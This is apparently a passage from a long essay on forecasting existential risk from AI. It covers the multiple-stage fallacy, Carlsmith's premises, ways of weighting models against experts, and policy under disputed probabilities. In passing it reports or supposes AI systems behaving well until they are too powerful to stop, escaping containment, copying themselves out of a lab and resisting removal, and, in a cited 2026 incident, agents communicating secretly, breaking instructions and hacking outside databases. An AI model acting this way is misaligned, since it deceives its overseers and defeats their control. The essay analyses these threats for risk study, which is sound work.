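Yudkowsky also objects to what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, and this objection applies directly to chains of probabilities such as Carlsmith's six premises. A person commits the fallacy by listing several stages that must all happen before some event, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. This method makes almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

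His example, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes in detail, is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

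Carlsmith warns about two of the causes in his own chain. People avoid probabilities close to 100%, and they struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. By the time Trump had won through four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was picturing in August. People also treat stages as necessary when they can be bypassed. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but there was no fight because Trump had already won enough delegates. A sceptic can also always add another stage, which lowers the final probability.

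The Trump case is less damning than it first appears. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use the market's 75% for the last two together, the total triples from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still low. Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. Yudkowsky also picked this single case after the forecast had failed, so we can't infer from it how often such chains give too low a probability.

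Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid method. The errors come from the numbers people put in and from stages that were never necessary. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* is a blogger's reply to Yudkowsky, who had called the blogger's estimate of the chances of cryonics "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The blogger agrees that people can misuse the method. Yudkowsky advises never using it, which goes too far, because judging a whole scenario at once also has a well-known fault. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable.

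A forecaster can avoid the worst of this error by estimating the later stages first. Silver could have imagined reading in March 2016 that Trump had won most of the early contests, then asked himself what odds he would give Trump of winning the nomination. If his answer was well above 25%, his last two probabilities were too low.

### Steps to catastrophe and steps to safety

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the objection to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He put his own probabilities into its three-premise version.

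| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems, once deployed, disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because he had worked quickly and might not have corrected enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. But his figures are also the best evidence that a chain of premises doesn't force anyone to a low answer. They also show where he and Carlsmith disagree, which the totals of 5% and 77% don't. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and very little of that difference comes from the first premise. His probability for the third premise is nearly five times as high, so they would learn most by arguing about whether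 humans could contain unsafe systems after deployment.

Soares's high risk estimates come from his view of what survival requires. He thinks someone has to use AI to end the period of danger, by reliably preventing every other AI system from destroying the world and then handing control to a process that will use the future well. This is a delicate job, whereas an AI system that is indifferent to people has a much wider choice of actions because it doesn't need to preserve anything. On this view, safety has a long list of requirements, and missing any one of them leads to catastrophe.

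Eli Lifland makes a version of this complaint by comparing AI to a strategy board game, in which good players think about which positions would put them on course to win. He thinks asking only how catastrophe might happen leads people to picture one dangerous system and forget how many developers there will be. In a hypothetical case where each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Lifland's own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at about 35–40%.

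Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of reaching a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of safe AI, mediocre outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that a state in which nobody deploys a disempowering system is important and that he could have emphasised it more. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

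Counting routes to disaster can mislead in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates each of many routes and adds them together will get a very large total. Suppose each of the ten developers in the example has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the forecaster is reluctant to assign any of them less than 5%. The true risk is just under 10%, but she will again calculate 40%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers makes the estimate too low when disaster requires every step and too high when any one route is enough.

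If the two approaches cover the same outcomes, the probability of catastrophe and the probability of safety must add up to 100%. A forecaster who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from the steps leading to it, and a 60% chance of safety from the steps leading to safety, has contradicted herself. She should find the contradiction before quoting either figure, because averaging them would hide it.

### When a rejection is legitimate

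This reasoning can protect any belief. Someone certain that AI is harmless can treat every alarming model as refuted by its own conclusion, and someone certain of doom can do the same with every reassuring one. The earlier calculation doesn't prevent this. If the forecaster had insisted that a sound model would give such a result only 0.1% of the time, her trust in the model would have fallen from 50% to about 0.3%, whatever the model contained.

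*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a common form of this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a forecast might be wrong and conclude that they can keep believing everything will be fine. But a model can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's seems to have erred in the more worrying one.

An expert can legitimately reject a model by naming a faulty premise. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and that using fixed values for such uncertain quantities made the model's forecasts too certain. Other people could check these criticisms without knowing when transformative AI would arrive.

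Naming the premise they reject is not enough if experts then choose a replacement to get the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo later recalled that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembered it, working with the model had changed his intuitions. Nobody can settle from memory which came first, but each new input can be compared with data, and the data since 2020 have favoured faster algorithmic progress.

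An expert may also reject a result before finding the faulty premise, provided their judgement has grounds that do not depend on the model. A bookkeeper can do this with a model of a corner shop because she knows such shops from experience. Independent grounds are harder to find in AI forecasting, where many of the experts have read the same few reports. Karnofsky described Cotra's biological anchors model as the biggest input into his thinking about dates, apart from his trust in other people's views. The closeness of his median, about 2060, to Cotra's 2052 was therefore not independent evidence for either date.

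## The case for weighing both

When two thermometers disagree, averaging their readings makes sense if both are slightly inaccurate, but not if one may be broken. Similarly, a forecaster who treats a model and an expert as two fallible sources needs one formula for combining their estimates if both are slightly inaccurate, and a different one if either may be entirely unreliable.

### A model that may be broken

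A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X|A) is the model's result, and P(not A) is the chance that the model has a serious flaw. P(X|not A) is a fallback, the probability the forecaster would give X if she had to discard the model. The fallback usually comes from judgement, so the formula combines judgement with the model's result.

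Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.001%, the chance that the model is seriously flawed is 10%, and the fallback estimate of the risk if it is flawed is 5%. The sound-model case contributes 0.0009% (90% × 0.001%) and the flawed-model case contributes 0.5% (10% × 5%), so the overall probability is about 0.5%, or 500 times the model's figure. A refined model that gave 0.0000001% would still leave the overall probability at about 0.5%. To lower it, the forecaster needs better evidence that the model is sound, or that the risk would be low even if it weren't.

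| Model's result | Overall probability (10% chance of a flaw, 5% fallback) |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 18.5% |
| 99.999% | 90.5% |

Very low results are therefore the most fragile. A flaw in the model could mean that the risk is even lower, but as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero. The reverse is true of results close to 100%. In the last row, for example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.001% to 9.5%.

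Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a miscalculation can kill a patient.

Physicists have made mistakes in arguments about the end of the world, too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, one group calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so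 far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below one in a trillion, so finding a flaw in an argument does not always overturn its conclusion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A physicist suggested in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that this estimate is wrong must be enormously greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

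Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: that the background theory is adequate, that the model applies the theory adequately, and that the calculation is correct. If these chances were, say, 80%, 60% and 99%, the argument would have about a 48% chance of being sound. Carlsmith's calculation is simple multiplication and almost certainly correct, so nearly all the doubt concerns the theory and how the model applies it.

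This changes how the formula applies to AI. Ord and colleagues say the formula makes little difference to moderate probabilities, but they are considering small chances of error. If there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's 5% rests on a serious flaw, a fallback estimate of 1% lowers the result to 3%, and a fallback estimate of 20% raises it to 12.5%. At this level of doubt, the formula gives the forecaster's judgement the same weight as the model.

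A second argument can make a conclusion more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But two AI risk models that use the same forecast of technical progress are not independent, and an error in that forecast may well make both wrong.

### Two imprecise sources

If neither the model nor the expert judgement is fundamentally flawed, the forecaster can average their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Averaging works best in log-odds rather than percentage points.

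Suppose a model gives 1.6%, the figure that the essay "Dissolving" AI Risk got from Carlsmith's premises, and an expert gives 15%. In log-odds these are −4.12 and −1.73. Assume that the model's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 2 and the expert's a standard deviation of 1, where an error is the distance from the estimate a much better-informed forecaster would give. Nobody has measured these sizes. They imply that the better-informed estimate has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.2% and 11% based on the model alone, or between 6% and 32% based on the expert alone.

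The precision of a source is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so it is 1/4 for the model and 1 for the expert. The model therefore gets 20% of the weight and the expert 80%. The weighted average is 0.2 × −4.12 + 0.8 × −1.73 = −2.21, which converts back to a probability of about 10%. If we swap the two standard deviations, the probability falls to 2.6%.

This calculation also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If they have a correlation of ρ, and their standard deviations are σₘ for the model and σₑ for the expert, the best weight for the model is

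(σₑ² − ρσₘσₑ) / (σₘ² + σₑ² − 2ρσₘσₑ)

With no correlation this is 1/5, as before. With a correlation of 0.5 it is (1 − 1)/(5 − 2), or zero, and the forecaster should use the expert's 15%. The model's error is then the expert's error plus extra noise, so the model adds nothing to the expert's estimate.

This could easily happen when the same experts supply both the judgement and the model's inputs. If they are all too worried about AI, or not worried enough, both numbers will be wrong in the same direction. But if the two error sizes were swapped, so that the model was more accurate, a correlation of 0.5 would instead give the expert's overall judgement no weight. The forecaster therefore still has to decide which source is more accurate.

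### Choosing between the two formulas

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), described two natural ways to combine models. The first assumes that exactly one model is correct, and the second assumes that all of them provide independent information. He added that neither assumption can really be true.

The choice of formula matters most when the model's result is extreme. With 90% of the weight on the model that gives 0.001% and the rest on the 5% fallback, the flawed-argument formula gives 0.5%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 0.002%, about 200 times lower. If the main worry is that the model is broken, averaging log-odds is a bad idea, because the more extreme the model's output is, the more it influences the average.

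Precision weighting can also conceal a contradiction. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, considered two estimates of a bet's value, 1,000 with an error of 10 and 10,000 with an error of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is nearly 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so at least one of the stated errors must be wrong.

In the AI example, the gap between 1.6% and 15% is about what we would expect from the assumed errors. If both errors were a tenth as large, the formula would still give 10%, but the gap would be over ten times larger than expected. Cotton-Barratt recommends rechecking the assumptions when models give very different answers, and the forecaster should do that here before averaging.

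### An interactive version of Carlsmith's model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023), part of the same project, turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the experts who reviewed his report.

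The reviewers disagreed widely, so the model can fit a distribution to their answers on each premise. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation to produce a second-order distribution, which covers different possible probabilities of catastrophe. One version implied that half of such experts would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above 15%.

Anyone who needs a single probability should use the mean of this distribution, because greater uncertainty about the inputs can lower the median without making the world any safer. When Martin and colleagues widened the distributions around Carlsmith's inputs, the median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved.

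Users can also combine the result with an "outside view", which looks at similar cases instead of the steps leading to catastrophe. They consider, for example, how often past predictions of extinction were well founded and what happened to other animals when humans arrived. They then score from 0 to 1 how strongly these comparisons point to catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give the outside view relative to Carlsmith's premises.

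The default settings favoured Carlsmith's premises, but participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights. They distrusted the detailed argument partly because investors didn't seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon, and because few people outside the field had examined the argument closely. They also thought that Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe made the risk look too low, and that the best remedy was to keep it and balance it with a list of steps to safety.

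The weights may matter less than the estimates being weighted. Suppose Carlsmith's premises give 5% and a user puts the outside view at 1%. Changing the weights from 3:1 in favour of the premises to 1:1 lowers the weighted average from 4% to 3%. If the user puts the outside view at 20% instead, the same change raises the average from 8.75% to 12.5%. Both the 1% and the 20% are matters of opinion, so the outside view also relies on judgement, though of a different kind from guessing the total directly.

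### Rival experts in one model

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) combined the views of two experts, Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, at each step instead of averaging their conclusions. They used a fault tree called ASI-PATH, which represents how an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in many fields, could cause a global catastrophe. The tree has six conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur. They treated three as certain and used the other three to represent the experts' dispute.

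Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. Goertzel replies that it would give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is hard. Bostrom also thinks that giving an AI human values is very difficult and that an AI would protect whatever goals it had. Goertzel is more hopeful about teaching it human values, and thinks that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values of their own. Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities, then decided how much weight each position deserved.

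| What has to go wrong | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Humans fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | |

The weighted averages for the three steps are 51%, 55% and 90.5%, which multiply to about 25%. Equal weights give 26%, but the two results are close only because the chosen weights favour Goertzel on the first two steps and Bostrom on the third, and these effects nearly cancel out.

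A simple average of the two experts' totals would be 31%. The results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about how each expert's answers are related. Averaging at each step assumes that if Bostrom is right about one step, he is no more likely to be right about the others, whereas averaging the totals assumes that each expert's views are either all right or all wrong. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since each man bases several of his answers on the same picture of AI.

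Baum and colleagues warn that they chose the numbers with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method. Bostrom and Goertzel didn't supply them, and both men could be wrong. The 25% is also probably too high, because it assumes, among other things, that somebody builds a self-improving AI. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel a 90% weight on the first step partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That argument was reasonable in 2017, but a forecaster today would have to check it again.

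The model is more useful for finding out which disagreements affect a decision. Isolating an AI from the outside world should make it easier to contain, but might make it harder to teach the AI human values. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation and Goertzel has opposed it. The right policy depends on how much isolation changes each of the first two probabilities, which can't be worked out from an average of the experts' totals.

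### Cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the GiveWell essay and co-founded the charity evaluator, proposes a looser way to combine sources, which he calls cluster thinking. People look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of the uncertain ones, however dramatic their conclusions. If a shaky argument suggests that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10. In what he calls sequence thinking, by contrast, people make their best guess about each question in one chain of reasoning and accept whatever follows.

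Karnofsky argues that one missing or misjudged step can make a long chain of reasoning go badly wrong, and that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without letting any of them dominate. He also thinks unusual conclusions need stronger support. For example, someone who knows he is drunk and has just concluded that he should jump off a height should distrust his reasoning even if he can't find the mistake.

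Robert Wiblin objected that cluster thinking makes people insensitive to scale. If we learned that the universe was 10²² times larger than we had thought, a cluster thinker might give space colonisation no more priority than before. He suspected that the method would rarely fail, but that it would do so in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky replied that ignoring such a discovery could be quite rational, and denied that his method worsened the average outcome to improve the typical one.

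The objection has less force for probabilities than for losses. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a model with only a 10% chance of being sound can add at most ten percentage points to the total. Losses have no such limit. A forecaster can reasonably limit a speculative model's influence on the probability of extinction, but that doesn't justify treating extinction as only slightly worse than an ordinary accident. Beckstead similarly says that one uncertain but very important consideration, such as a possible nuclear meltdown, should be able to outweigh several trivial ones.

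Another problem is that cluster thinking can look a lot like rationalising. Helen Toner noted that people who are rationalising also produce a new argument whenever someone refutes the last one. Beckstead worried about doing this himself, since a person with ten arguments can always tell a critic that nine remain. He suggested rechecking the others whenever one is badly weakened. Karnofsky admitted that he often confuses cluster thinking with rationalising in other people.

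He also sees drawbacks to cluster thinking. He thinks sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas and explaining them to others, and he admits that he at first resisted several arguments he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophes. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final decision. But cluster thinking can lead to a decision without producing a probability, so a forecaster still needs a way to arrive at one.

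### Past cases as a third source

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes provide a starting estimate. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several for superhuman AI, including earlier inventions that seemed threatening, other extinction risks, and the arrival of newly intelligent species. These classes give probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Their estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI might control range from 5% to 60%. The risk of existential catastrophe should lie between the extinction and control estimates, because it includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

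History doesn't settle the dispute, because the risk it suggests depends on which species we compare AI to. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk if humans are the right comparison. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of none besides humans that caused extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. The average across the roughly 450 primate species is about 0.1%.

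Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones a high or low answer depends on.

The method of averaging matters too. Freitas-Groff's weighted average of the fifty-year extinction risks is about 4% if he averages the probabilities directly, and about 0.03% if he uses the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds. Suppose we add one of these averages to the earlier example, alongside the model's 1.6% and the expert's 15%, with an error of 2 and independent of both. The combined answer is 8.5% with the higher figure and 3.9% with the lower one. This calculation does not account for the fact that Freitas-Groff's figures cover extinction only. Independence is also doubtful,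 because good forecasters often start from past cases, so their judgement may already reflect those cases.

### Counting the same judgement twice

An expert who distrusts a model because of its result, and then averages that result with her own judgement, is likely to count her judgement twice. In the earlier example, the expert's 15% already has 80% of the weight. Suppose she sees the model's 1.6%, thinks it absurdly low, and doubles the model's assumed error from 2 to 4. The combined answer rises from 10% to 13%. She has learned nothing new about AI or how the model works, but she has used her judgement once to reduce the model's weight and again in the average.

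A surprising result can be a good reason to trust a model less, but it is also evidence that her own judgement may be wrong. If she doubles the error she assigns to each, the weights stay the same and the answer is still 10%, with more uncertainty around it. A single calculation can account for both possibilities, provided she decides before seeing the result how much she would expect a sound model to surprise her.

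Double counting is harder to notice when someone else has already adjusted a model's result. The blogger who overruled his own model had already included his general scepticism in his final estimate of 3.38%, so averaging that figure with the same scepticism counts it twice. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also use judgement to adjust their model's results. Readers who want to weigh a model against an expert should therefore use the model's unadjusted result.

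### Where the weights come from

The best basis for a weight is a record of accuracy on similar questions. Forecasters can also use error rates in comparable calculations, or see whether an independent team gets the same result. Disagreement between experts gives a rough lower limit on the model's error. Carlsmith, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares got totals of 5%, 30%, 44% and 77% from versions of the same argument. In log-odds, these have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the error of 2 assumed for the model earlier is not outlandish. But four people are a small sample, and they could all be wrong in the same direction, which their disagreement wouldn't reveal.

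Judgement is still needed to decide which past questions are similar, how much an AI risk model resembles a biomedical paper, and whether two experts are independent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested and have to come from experts' qualitative assessments. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People have to work with the rough numbers they have when doing nothing is also a choice.

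Forecasters can make the weights harder to manipulate by writing them down before running the model, or by asking someone who hasn't seen the result to choose them. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then take turns criticising each other's work. If a model gives an alarmingly high result, the second team should instead argue that the danger is small.

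## The case for relying on neither number

Averaging a model's estimate with an expert's helps only if at least one of them contains information about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put his p(doom) at 10–20%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in September 2026 he called Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "not unreasonable". But according to Axios, he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, the average of several such numbers is also a guess.

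The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't object to academic forecasting or to companies using forecasts privately. But they argue that while a gambler doesn't have to explain his odds for the Kentucky Derby, a government that bans the open release of AI models owes people an explanation, because a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

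### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is perfect, so this is a matter of degree. But Freitas-Groff's comparisons gave extinction risks that differed more than a thousandfold, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a premium.

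A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. Data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of inferring an AI's computing needs from the brain's, as Ajeya Cotra did to forecast when powerful AI will arrive. Even a perfect forecast of that date wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

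That leaves personal judgement, which also supplied the numbers in Joe Carlsmith's chain. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons contain the sort of speculation anybody might offer, such as that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

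Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions cannot show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

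This calculation overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. Suppose instead that someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the error. But the events would have to resemble AI catastrophe to tell us much about a forecaster's judgement of AI, so the lack of comparable cases is still a problem.

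Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report the mean of their range, when the median may be closer to what they believe. But the mean is the right number for most decisions, as it was for the spread of results from Carlsmith's premises.

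### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adding that the effects of each policy are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for instance, might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues against such restrictions without using any probabilities of catastrophe. They still list the 2024 essay among the "foundational essays" in *At a glance*, a guide to their work.

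They have since conceded, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), that multiplying probabilities by losses is a good way to show how little the world spends on preventing pandemics. They cite a 2019 report warning of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, when adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1–2 per person a year. They still reject the same reasoning for existential risk from AI, which is consistent with their argument because pandemics have happened before.

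### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. Hickman asked how much the risk would increase and what range they meant.

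Arithmetic supports her. If a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, a precaution that cuts its probability by a fraction r saves p × r × L on average. It is worth a cost of C when

p > C / (r × L)

A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the precaution is therefore acting as if p were below that level, though its decision doesn't imply an exact value. A government may also reject a precaution as illegitimate. The formula also shows that p alone is not enough. As a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, policymakers need to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) figure doesn't measure.

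Words such as "negligible" can hide assumptions that numbers make explicit, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise that estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had only called the risk negligible and the attack alarming, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

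Hickman also argues that forecasts are useful for tracking how a risk changes. Metaculus's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while news outlets were still contradicting each other. The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works in geopolitics.

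The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that people who have no idea of the odds should still want society to spend something on investigating and reducing the risk, unless they can rule out disaster with extreme confidence, perhaps to within one in a million. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk rarely say whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Chappell's case for spending is a strong argument for research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund, but a much weaker one for an expensive restriction that might backfire.

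Another commenter objected that people who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, and following it could be very harmful if the risk is high.

### Choosing a policy without agreeing on the risk

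Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Experts dispute whether its probability is 1% or 10%, and a government can choose between two precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in risk | Average saving if risk is 1% | Average saving if risk is 10% | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $0.1 trillion | 20% | $0.2 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.5% |
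| Long pause in AI development | $2 trillion | 50% | $0.5 trillion | $5 trillion | 4% |

The tests are worth their cost whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so the government can introduce them without settling the dispute. The decision to pause does depend on which figure is right, because a pause loses $1.5 trillion on average if the risk is 1% and gains $3 trillion if it is 10%.

A government that can adopt only one of these policies might choose the one that does tolerably well across the whole range. If it chooses the tests and the risk is 10%, it does $1.1 trillion worse than with the pause. If it chooses the pause and the risk is 1%, it does $1.6 trillion worse than with the tests. The tests therefore have the smaller worst-case loss relative to the alternative. But the ranking would reverse if the highest credible estimate were above about 12%, so the government still has to answer Hickman's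 question about the range.

The result also depends on the other inputs. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might judge the catastrophe 100 times as bad, which would make the pause worthwhile at a risk of just 0.04%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes any probability decisive. If they are right that restrictions could make AI more dangerous, a higher starting risk would be a reason against the pause.

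*AI as Normal Technology* lists policies that should help whatever happens, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. *Radical Optionality*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, similarly calls for governments to build the capacity to handle a broad range of outcomes. It assumes a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, which is itself a rough probability. *AI as Normal Technology* also cautiously recommends some policies, such as encouraging open models, that Narayanan and Kapoor admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if they think such a superintelligence is fairly unlikely, at least for now.

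### Warning signs and better information

People who disagree about the overall risk may still agree on what to do after a particular event. Suppose both sides in the example expect 90% of possible catastrophes to follow some clear warning, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory and resisting removal. The sceptic puts the total risk at 1% and the chance of the warning at 10%, so the risk after it would be 0.9%/10%, or 9%. The worried expert puts the total risk at 10% and the chance of the warning at 60%, so the risk after it would be 15%. Both figures are above the 4% at which the pause becomes worthwhile. If the warning never comes, both estimates would be below 4%. The two sides can therefore agree now to pause if and only if the warning comes, provided a pause then would still be early enough to work.

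The warning event has to be important and easy to recognise. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, because the question only required AI to match people in graduate exams, but they thought such a result would be weak evidence even of whether AI could replace workers. Intentions are also a poor basis for a threshold. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, AI agents communicated secretly, broke instructions and hacked into outside databases, yet Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. A threshold based on unauthorised access would avoid that dispute.

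Governments can also pay for research before making an expensive choice. Suppose an official thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, and considers the pause on its own. An immediate pause would gain $0.75 trillion on average. If research could first reveal the true figure, the official would pause only if the risk was 10%, for an average gain of $1.5 trillion. The research would be worth up to $0.75 trillion, less any harm from the delay.

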